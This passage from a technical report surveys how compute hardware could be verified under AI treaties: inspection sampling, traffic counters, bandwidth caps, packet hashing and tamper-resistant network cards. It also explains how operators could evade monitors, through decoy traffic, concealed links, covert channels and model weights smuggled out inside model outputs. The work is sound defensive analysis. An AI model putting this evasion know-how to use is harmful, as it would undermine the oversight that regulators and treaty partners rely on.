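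The list therefore has to come from a source other than the cards, and preferably not from the operator alone. The manufacturer's parts lists and shipping records would give the expected number of servers and ports.

Finding undeclared data centres remains a separate job. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a wider search would find more. Another monitoring proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), covers traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world, but it too excludes undeclared computing resources.

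### Random inspections

Inspectors can look for links that both ends conceal. An exact formula can replace the earlier approximation for altered cards. Suppose *k* of *n* servers have made false statements and inspectors open *m* servers at random. Let C(*n*, *m*) be the number of ways to choose *m* servers from *n*. All of these samples are equally likely, and C(*n* − *k*, *m*) of them contain only honest servers. The chance of picking at least one false server is therefore

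*P* = 1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)

For 1,000 servers, 10 of them false, and 100 inspections, the fraction works out as

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35

so the inspectors have about a 65 percent chance of opening at least one false server. The table adds the results for other numbers of false servers.

| False servers among 1,000 | Chance of opening at least one in 100 inspections | Inspections needed for a 90 percent chance |
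|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 900 |
| 10 | 65% | 205 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 44 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the same calculation to plan nuclear inspections. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) combines it with the chance that an inspector who examines a defective item recognises the defect. If inspectors recognised 80 percent of the false servers they opened, the 65 percent in the example would fall to about 57 percent.

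*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calculates how many chips a verifier must inspect to find traces of a large training run. Such a run necessarily occupies many chips, but a bridge between clusters might need only one server. Repeating the inspections would help if the bridge stayed in place. Twelve monthly rounds of 100 inspections would have a 72 percent chance of reaching a single false server among 1,000. Inspectors could also visit every contradictory or one-sided link first, then sample the rest at random.

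The operator must not be able to influence which servers are chosen for inspection. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a method for auditing private datasets that a verifier could adapt. The data's owner first registers a hash of every item with several independent servers. A public randomness beacon, which produces a new random number every few seconds, then determines the sample. A data centre's operator could commit to all its attachment statements in this way before anyone knew which servers the inspectors would open.

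The method also has to stop the operator from drawing several samples and revealing only the best one. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 1,000 items are bad and each sample contains 100, five hidden attempts would raise the operator's chance of escaping detection from 35 to 88 percent. They prevent this by allowing only one commitment under each agreed name.

A server can change after the draw, unlike a registered data file. An operator who learned that inspectors had chosen server 6 could move its cable to switch Y before they arrived, which would make the false statement true. Inspectors would have to be on site when the beacon selected the server, or check on switch Y when the link last came up.

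## What the card can measure of the traffic

A map of confirmed links shows which machines could exchange data, but not how much they exchange. A card could supply some of this information by counting the bytes that pass through each port, holding a port below an agreed speed, or hashing every packet. Current cards can count bytes easily, but a BlueField-3 cannot hash every packet at full speed.

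### Missing traffic as a sign of a hidden link

Large training jobs produce heavy and distinctive traffic. According to AMD, the GPUs all send at full speed at once, for example 400 gigabits per second, and repeat these bursts each time they combine their results.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the volume for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients takes up about 1.34 terabytes. They assume that each node, meaning a server or rack with its own copy of the model, sends and receives one set per training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the node's traffic is

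2 × 1.34 terabytes / 10 seconds ≈ 270 gigabytes per second

or about 23 petabytes a day.

Suppose an operator declares that a GB200 rack spent a day on such a job, but the rack's cards counted only 1 terabyte of traffic. Either the rack did not do that work, or it exchanged its gradients over a link that the cards do not cover, such as an undeclared network card. The attachment statements would not have revealed this discrepancy, because every declared cable could still be in place.

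The expected traffic depends on how the developer divides the work. If each copy of the model were spread evenly over 16 nodes, each node would exchange only its own share of the gradients, about 17 gigabytes per second, plus the intermediate results that pass between nodes. A job that fits in one scale-up system, such as a 72-GPU rack, can run over NVLink alone, so a low count at the network cards would be normal.

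A dishonest operator could send meaningless data over the declared cables to raise the count to the expected level. It could also carry training traffic over a hidden link and declare that the rack was doing inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. Inference needs little outside communication, so the low count would match the false declaration. Missing traffic can therefore expose a hidden link only if the operator has claimed work that should keep the declared links busy.

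### Byte counters in a four-GPU experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the opposite case, in which heavy traffic on a declared link reveals training on servers that are supposed to be doing inference. They used two servers with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs each, connected by 100-gigabit Ethernet. A small program on each server read the network counters and exported the values every 15 seconds.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
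|---|---|
| Training two language models, of 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

Training therefore produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second and an alert if the total exceeds 2 gigabytes in an hour. The hourly alert is stricter for steady traffic, since 2 gigabytes an hour averages about 0.56 megabytes per second.

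Low-communication training, in which servers combine their results only occasionally, weakens this inference. In one test it cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, although the remaining bursts were still large enough to detect.

Honest operators can also exceed the limit. Loading a model onto the GPUs exceeded it in the experiment, and a busier image service might too. Under a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second, loading a 405-billion-parameter model (810 gigabytes) would take more than nine days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing infrequent bursts, or loading models through a server that the verifier trusts. Loading sends data in only one direction, which helps distinguish it from training.

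A more serious difficulty is that the text model in the experiment fitted on a single server, whereas DeepSeek spreads one model over 18 servers that have to exchange intermediate results while they generate answers. A limit on each server's traffic would block such inference, so the verifier would have to treat the 18 servers as one group and limit only the traffic that enters or leaves it. A card's total byte count is not enough for that, because it does not separate traffic within the group from traffic to the outside.

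### What a DPU would add to the counters

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their monitor "trivially spoofable" because it is software that runs on the operator's own machines. They want the operator to attest that the monitor covers all the links between nodes and that nobody has tampered with the figures.

A DPU would help protect the traffic counts from tampering by a tenant. NVIDIA's DOCA Telemetry Service already collects counters on the card, and in zero-trust mode the host cannot read the physical port's counters. A tenant who controls the host would have to break into the card to change the counts. An operator who administers the card could still falsify them. The card's signed measurements do not include a byte count, so the verifier would need the same kind of attested reporting program that the attachment statement requires.

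A DPU could also help detect short bursts of traffic by keeping a running total of bytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that an alarm based on the speed at each 15-second sample could miss a burst between samples, but a running total would include those bytes at the next reading. The card would have to sign the total along with the time of the last reset, since an operator could otherwise restart the counter to hide a burst.

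It is harder to establish whether the monitor covers every link. Even in the experiment, it covered only the main Ethernet connection and PCIe, not the management networks. A DPU's counters would also miss any link that the DPU neither carries nor controls, such as the back-end links of a DGX B200 or the cable of an undeclared card.

The switch at the other end of each cable can provide a check on the card's byte count. The bytes that a card sends should equal the bytes that the switch port receives, apart from a few damaged packets, so an operator would have to falsify both counts consistently. Decoy traffic would still pass this check because it actually crosses the cable.

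### Limits enforced by the card

A card that enforces a limit prevents heavy traffic on the links it controls, so the verifier does not have to detect violations afterwards. Decoy traffic does not help the operator, because it counts toward the same limit. If a training run needs 2 gigabytes per second between servers, a limit of 1 megabyte per second would make that communication take 2,000 times as long.

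Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering company Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of individual trays. They describe the prototype as a success but give no speeds or design details.

In a GB200 rack, where the DPUs do not control the back-end network, the operator would have to disconnect that network or limit it separately. Disconnecting it would not be enough, because the rack's BlueField-3 cards can still carry 1.8 terabytes per second on the front-end network. The verifier would also need signed evidence of the limit's value and any change to it, since an administrator who can set a limit can normally raise it.

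### The calculation behind a cap of 1 gigabit per second

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a cap of 1 gigabit per second in each direction for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. The company based the cap on a calculation, generated with Anthropic's Claude, that estimates the most traffic honest inference could need.

The example model has 6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 400 billion for each token, a short piece of text such as part of a word. Reading one token of input takes about two operations for each parameter in use, or 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations. The rack is assumed to sustain 3.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, half its peak speed. The most input it can process is therefore

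3.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> / (8 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 450,000 tokens per second

Text averages about four bytes per token, which gives 1.8 megabytes per second. Tripling this to allow for encryption, formatting and repeated messages gives 5 or 6 megabytes per second. Images need more bytes per token, so requests with many images could reach 30 to 60 megabytes per second.

Output needs less bandwidth. The rack can generate about 100,000 tokens per second, which takes 1 to 2 megabytes per second as text. Services that return embeddings, which are long lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, could need about 10 megabytes per second.

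The cap of 1 gigabit per second equals 125 megabytes per second, which is about twice the highest of these estimates and less than 1/40,000 of the combined capacity of the rack's front-end and back-end cards. It allows about 1.7 megabytes per second per GPU, compared with 0.5 under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit for their two-GPU servers.

Lucid Computing averages the traffic over 60 seconds, so a rack could send 7.5 gigabytes in one burst and then send nothing for the rest of the minute. Loading the 6-terabyte model at the capped speed would take about 13 hours.

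The proposal places the limit on the rack's connection to the outside, not on cards inside the servers. If the BlueField-3 cards enforced it, the operator would have to divide 1 gigabit per second among 36 cards. An equal split would give each card about 28 megabits per second and would slow a busy tray even when the rest of the rack was idle. To adjust the shares to demand, the cards would have to coordinate, and the verifier would have to trust the software that coordinated them.

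Lucid Computing estimates that training a 60-trillion-parameter model under its full design would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours. That penalty is inversely proportional to the bandwidth cap, so raising the cap to 10 gigabits per second would reduce it to about 35 times. The penalty also depends on a router that sends requests to racks at random. If the operator could choose which racks were behind each router, the penalty could fall to about 25 times even with the original cap. Lucid Computing has not yet built or tested the system, and the cap would not stop an operator from training a model small enough to fit in one rack.

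### Hashing every packet at 400 gigabits per second

Byte counts and limits do not show what the data contains. A hash of every packet would let a verifier check the contents later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a scheme in which taps on the cables compute the hashes, and an auditor can demand the original data behind a hash and have a separate facility examine it. The operator must therefore keep the data or be able to reproduce it exactly. A 400-gigabit link running at full speed carries about 4.3 petabytes a day in one direction.

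The 2026 benchmark in Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether existing hardware could produce the hashes fast enough. A 400-gigabit-per-second link can carry 595 million of the smallest Ethernet packets per second, or about 32 million packets of 1,500 bytes.

The hashes also have to be long enough that two different packets are unlikely to share one. If there are *N* possible hashes, the first such collision occurs on average after about

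√(π*N*/2) packets

With 64-bit hashes, *N* = 2<sup>64</sup>, and the formula gives 5.4 billion packets. A stream of the smallest packets would reach that number in nine seconds. With 128-bit hashes, reaching the corresponding number would take more than 1,000 years. Length alone does not prevent deliberate collisions, though. Amodo Design shows that someone could change the amount of a transfer from 1,000 to 9,000 and adjust a few other characters so that CRC32, a common checksum, stayed the same.

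Amodo Design tried two methods on a BlueField-3 with 16 Arm cores and 32 gigabytes of memory. The first computed the hashes in software on the Arm cores, but no algorithm reached 400 gigabits per second. The second used the card's encryption hardware, which can produce a short authentication code for a packet without encrypting it. Throughput with this method levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second, whatever the packet size.

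The limit came from the card's memory, not its encryption hardware. To hash a packet, the hardware reads it from memory, computes a short code, and writes both the packet and the code back. Each packet therefore crosses the connection to memory twice, although the verifier needs only the code.

The BlueField-3 can also encrypt packets as they pass through, without storing them in memory first. NVIDIA advertises 400 gigabits per second for this method, but the software receives only a pass or fail result for each packet. To obtain the code, it would have to copy the whole packet into memory, which brings back the same bottleneck. The code also covers a sequence number, so two packets with identical contents would get different codes.

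For comparison, Amodo Design used a server with a 32-core AMD EPYC 9354P processor, which can run 64 threads at once. Several algorithms exceeded 400 gigabits per second on data already in memory. The table shows how many threads they needed to keep up with packets arriving over the network.

| Packet size | AES-128-GMAC | SipHash-1-3-128 | BLAKE3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 or 512 bytes | Did not keep up | Did not keep up | Did not keep up |
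| 1,500 bytes | 63 threads | 48 threads | Did not keep up |
| 4,096 bytes | 16 threads | 32 threads | Did not keep up |
| 9,000 bytes | Kept up | Kept up | Kept up |

A server processor can hash the traffic on a 400-gigabit link if the packets are large, as they often are in AI data centres. But this takes up much of the processor, and a DGX B200 has eight such links on its back end alone. Using the host's processor would also put the hashing under the tenant's control. Amodo Design concludes that checking 10,000 or more links would probably require specialised chips.

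The two faster algorithms in the table use a secret key and protect against forged data only if the operator doesn't have that key, which is another drawback on a card that the operator administers. BLAKE3 can work without a secret key, but it was the slowest of the three on packets of ordinary size.

These results apply to links at full speed. Under Lucid Computing's cap, a whole rack could send no more than 1 gigabit per second, less than a hundredth of what one BlueField-3 hashed with its encryption hardware. At that speed, the Arm cores could probably run BLAKE3 in software, so the card could enforce the limit and record the traffic that passes through it.

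## Network cards and taps built for an outside verifier

Software on a commercial DPU could write attachment statements and count traffic, but the operator would still administer the card, because vendors design DPUs for operators. Oracle's Acceleron Converged NIC, for example, combines the server's network card and Oracle's control computer on one chip, with a fixed hardware barrier between them. The barrier protects the control computer from tenants but doesn't restrict Oracle. Researchers and companies have proposed other equipment for verifiers who distrust the operator, but all of it is still at the design or prototype stage.

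### A network card that enforces agreed rules

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small open-source processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could block or encrypt it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its keys and permanently disable the accelerator. New firmware would need signatures from several parties, so an operator alone could not install firmware that reports falsely.

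A processor in this position could monitor scale-up links as well as the network, but it would require changes around every accelerator. Petrie and Aarne later estimated that accelerators with built-in features would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier AI development. They judged the NIC the most promising of the parts that other companies could modify.

The NIC already carries the traffic between servers, and it can read GPU memory over PCIe. It is usually simpler than a server's main processor, which gives attackers fewer ways in. Operators can swap it for another maker's card, as AWS does in its GB200 racks. Encrypted cluster formation, in which the operator declares which servers may send data to which others, would identify the server's communication partners to the card. Each card creates a random session key for its outgoing data and encrypts a copy of that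 key for each approved recipient.

A verifier looking for a hidden cluster would learn more from the declared list, which identifies the devices at the far end of a connection, than from an attachment statement, which identifies the switch at the end of the first cable. Even a leaf switch that has not been tampered with can forward data to an undeclared server.

Each card uses one session key for all its recipients, since AI workloads often send the same data to many devices. An attacker who compromised one recipient could therefore read everything the card sent and forge messages from it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the card occasionally sign a record of its past messages with its private key, which would limit forgery but not eavesdropping. Switches that add up gradients in transit would also need the keys, so they would have to meet the same security standards as the cards.

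Petrie and Aarne caution that large cloud companies already have their own methods of setting up clusters and their own hardware for network management and encryption, and that replacing these would probably be possible but costly. They also warn that a card on the main data path has to keep up with the network, ideally encrypting 800 or 1,600 gigabits per second, and may need redesigning each time networks get faster.

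The card would also miss scale-up traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate what it would cost to encrypt the 900 gigabytes per second of an H100's NVLink traffic. At about 75 operations per byte, on a chip capable of 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations per second, the share of its computing power would be

900 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75 / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 3 percent

This is affordable, but the encryption would have to happen on or beside the GPU. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* instead proposes placing a small open-source chip beneath the accelerator's memory to observe memory traffic directly. It should be able to observe data that arrived over a scale-up link and was then stored in memory, but nobody could add it to an accelerator that has already left the factory.

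Governments that did not build a new processor also need a reason to trust it. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three processors from different makers and have them vote, although a single compromised one might be able to sabotage the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in the design could introduce a subtle flaw to exploit later.

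They estimate that assessing existing NICs would take 2 to 4 person-years and designing an open-source processor for future ones would take 10 to 40. A tamper-evident enclosure would take another 2 to 10. If the parts fitted easily into current servers, deployment could follow within two to four years.

### TNIC and consistent messages

In *TNIC*, Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) built a working card for a narrower purpose, letting servers cooperate even if some of them are lying. Such systems normally need 3*f* + 1 servers to tolerate *f* dishonest ones, but they need only 2*f* + 1 if every message has transferable authentication and non-equivocation. Transferable authentication means any recipient can check who originally sent a message, even after someone else has forwarded it. Non-equivocation means a sender cannot give different recipients conflicting messages.

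TNIC runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Its trusted core sits between the host's memory and the hardware that forms network packets. The core stores a secret key and two counters for each connection, one for messages sent and one for messages received. For each outgoing message it advances the sending counter and computes

*α* = HMAC(*k*, message, counter, card identifier)

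HMAC is a standard way to compute a short code from the data and a secret key, here *k*. The receiving card checks *α* by recomputing it and checks that the counter has the next expected value. It delivers the message to its host only if both checks succeed.

Suppose two treaty partners each have a TNIC card and should receive the same series of messages from a server. The server's software reports to the first partner that port 1 connects to switch L3, and the server's card numbers this message 7. The software then tries to report to the second partner that port 1 connects to switch L4. The server's card numbers this message 8, and the second partner's card rejects it because message 7 has not arrived.

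The software could still send both partners the same false statement. TNIC authenticates messages but does not attest cabling. Its core has no information about which switch is at the other end of the cable, and untrusted host software writes the messages. The partners also need cards of their own, because *α* is an HMAC and an outsider without the shared key cannot check it.

Giantsidi and colleagues used Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols, to verify a model of how the cards start up, attest themselves and exchange messages. They proved that a card accepts only messages from genuine TNIC cards, and accepts them in order, without gaps or repeats. The proofs cover only the protocols, so a mistake in the hardware code could still break these guarantees. That code is 2,114 lines long, so a full review is realistic. When they ran comparable systems entirely inside protected virtual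 machines on AMD processors, the trusted code came to about 2.3 million lines, nearly all of it the operating system.

The proofs also assume that the card's manufacturer and supply chain are honest. The manufacturer installs a secret key in each card at the factory. The company that supplies the TNIC design later sends a nonce, checks the card's signed reply, and only then delivers the circuit design and the message keys. A verifier therefore has to trust both companies.

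TNIC computed *α* in 23 microseconds, less than half the time needed by the protected environments built into Intel and AMD processors, and applications ran up to six times as fast with it. But Giantsidi and colleagues did not have enough cards for the application tests, so they ran them on ordinary servers and added TNIC's measured delays in software.

Messages took 3 to 20 times as long with TNIC as with an unprotected version of the same network hardware. The delay grows with message size because the hardware cannot parallelize the HMAC calculation. The prototype also has a 100-gigabit port and supports at most 32 connections, so it could not carry the back-end traffic of a large AI cluster. It is fast enough for attachment statements, which are short and infrequent.

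### Fingerprints at the edge of the data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes moving the check from the server to the edge of the data centre. Traffic on every external link would pass through a device that hashes it.

The design relies on passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre between two outgoing fibres. A splitter has no processor or software, so neither side has to trust one. Splitters alone are not enough, because an operator could hide messages in details that the hashes don't cover. Each connection has a port number in its packet headers, for example. Someone who chose between two such numbers for each of 1,000 connections per second could send about 10 megabytes of hidden data a day. The device therefore also has active parts, and processes outgoing traffic as follows:

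1. The operator and the verifier each supply a random-number generator. Both generators commit to a number before either reveals it, and the device combines the two numbers so that neither side controls the result.
2. An active component overwrites the free header fields, using the combined random numbers where a field has to be unpredictable. Both sides can check the new values through splitters.
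3. The component holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
4. The verifier's processor hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives the operator a copy, so the operator can confirm that no private data leaves with them.
5. The operator's own component controls the timing of the hashes, in case the verifier's processor tries to signal through it. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this component has not altered any hashes.

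Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls, because each can check its output. This avoids the hard problem of verifying the chip itself. The paper cites a survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single method is good enough against a highly capable adversary.

The verifier can check a random sample of the records. If 0.1 percent of them are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. For each challenge, the separate facility that examines the data would repeat the computations to confirm that the declared work produced it. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, a deliberately pessimistic estimate is that the operator must keep 1,260 petabytes of data a year, which would require about €22.5 million of hard drives.

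Tapping the network at its edge greatly reduces the traffic to hash. By the same estimate, the 100,000 GPUs send about 40 gigabytes per second to users. With one 400-gigabit back-end port each, they could exchange 5 million gigabytes per second among themselves. The paper leaves taps on the back-end network to later work.

The device cannot establish which switch a server is connected to, but it could help check for hidden bridges between clusters. If two supposedly separate clusters each had their own device, gradients passing between them would have to cross both devices or use an undeclared link. If both clusters were behind the same device, their exchange would not appear in the hashes. The device also would not detect a secret training run inside the data centre until someone tried to send out the results.

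Physical inspection is therefore essential. Inspectors have to confirm that no other cable leaves the building and then keep watching the site. They also have to consider radio transmitters, signals sent along power lines and signals carried by heat. A scale-up fibre leading to a neighbouring building would defeat the scheme just as an undeclared network cable would.

Some hidden communication would remain even with perfect inspections, because a model's answers can carry hidden data. The paper estimates about 0.1 bits per token with existing checks. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could then leak

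200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which is enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer. More exact repetition of the computations would reduce the leak, but nobody has yet built the device or tested it against determined attackers.

### Two devices in series

Lucid Computing briefly mentions another way for rivals to share control. Each side could make its own device to enforce the bandwidth cap, and the two devices would sit in series on the rack's external connection.

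If the operator's device allows *b*<sub>1</sub> bytes per second and the verifier's allows *b*<sub>2</sub>, the most that can pass through both is

min(*b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>)

The cap therefore holds as long as one of the devices works correctly. If the operator secretly turned off its own limit, the verifier's device would still enforce 1 gigabit per second.

Two devices are less conclusive when they only count traffic, because a mismatch between their totals shows that at least one is wrong but not which. They also make the rack's connection less reliable, since it fails if either device fails. If each works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, both work at once only about 99.8 percent of the time. The verifier could also disconnect the rack on purpose, and an operator might accept that risk with its own regulator but not with a foreign rival.

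An operator may also worry that the verifier's device would copy its data. A device that only limits traffic does not need to read the data, so the operator could encrypt everything before it reaches the device.

The devices could be ordinary network equipment, but the rest of Lucid Computing's design would be disruptive. Racks could only answer requests, so model developers would have to move web searches and code execution to machines elsewhere. Inspectors would have to open the servers at least once to look for undeclared network hardware, especially wireless parts, and then rely on cameras and repeated spot checks to make sure nobody ran a cable around the two devices.

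### Installed cards or separate equipment

The table compares these designs with a commercial DPU. None of them reports scale-up links, but the two designs placed at a boundary can enclose those links if inspectors confirm that no link leaves the enclosed area.

| Equipment | Retrofit effort | Whom the verifier must trust | Scale-up links | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial DPU | Low where cards are installed; needs new attested software | The card's maker and the operator | Not covered | Up to 800 Gb/s on a BlueField-4 |
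| NIC with agreed rules | High; new firmware or a new card in each server, plus seals | The processor's designers and makers, subject to audits | Not covered | Target of 800 or 1,600 Gb/s per card |
| TNIC | High; a new card in each server | The card's maker and the supplier of its design | Not covered | 100 Gb/s per card |
| Hashing device at the data centre's edge | Moderate; few devices, but a closely monitored site | Its own equipment and inspectors | Enclosed, not recorded | About 40 GB/s for 100,000 GPUs |
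| Two limiters in series | Moderate; two devices per rack, plus software changes | Its own device and inspectors | Enclosed, not recorded | Capped at 1 Gb/s per rack |

One reason to use cards that are already installed is speed. Petrie and Aarne want verification hardware ready by 2027, because AI developers may still be using the data centres of the current building boom after 2030, and they consider firmware and software changes the fastest to deploy. The BlueField-3 already has a certified identity and signed firmware measurements. Cards inside the servers can also supply details that equipment at the boundary cannot, such as which server is connected to which switch. Using these cards leaves the cluster free to train models, which a tight cap on every rack would prevent.

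An advantage of separate equipment is that the operator does not hold its passwords. A verifier can choose who makes it, inspect it before installation and use the same design with servers from NVIDIA, AMD or Huawei. There may also be far fewer devices to protect. With two limiters per rack, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs in GB200 racks would have about 2,800 limiters, compared with about 150,000 BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7 cards in the same racks.

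That advantage depends on the inspectors finding every cable, since a single missed one can bypass a boundary device completely. Installed cards do not solve this problem, because they cannot detect an extra card in the same server. A verifier who has to inspect the building anyway gains less from trusting the operator's cards.

Installed cards are probably the better choice for a domestic regulator that trusts the cloud company, because they are cheaper. Between rival states, equipment at the boundary is a sounder basis for verification, and statements from the cards could help inspectors decide which servers to open. Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest that protected software on existing processors could provide some verification under a treaty while engineers develop hardware that both sides trust more.
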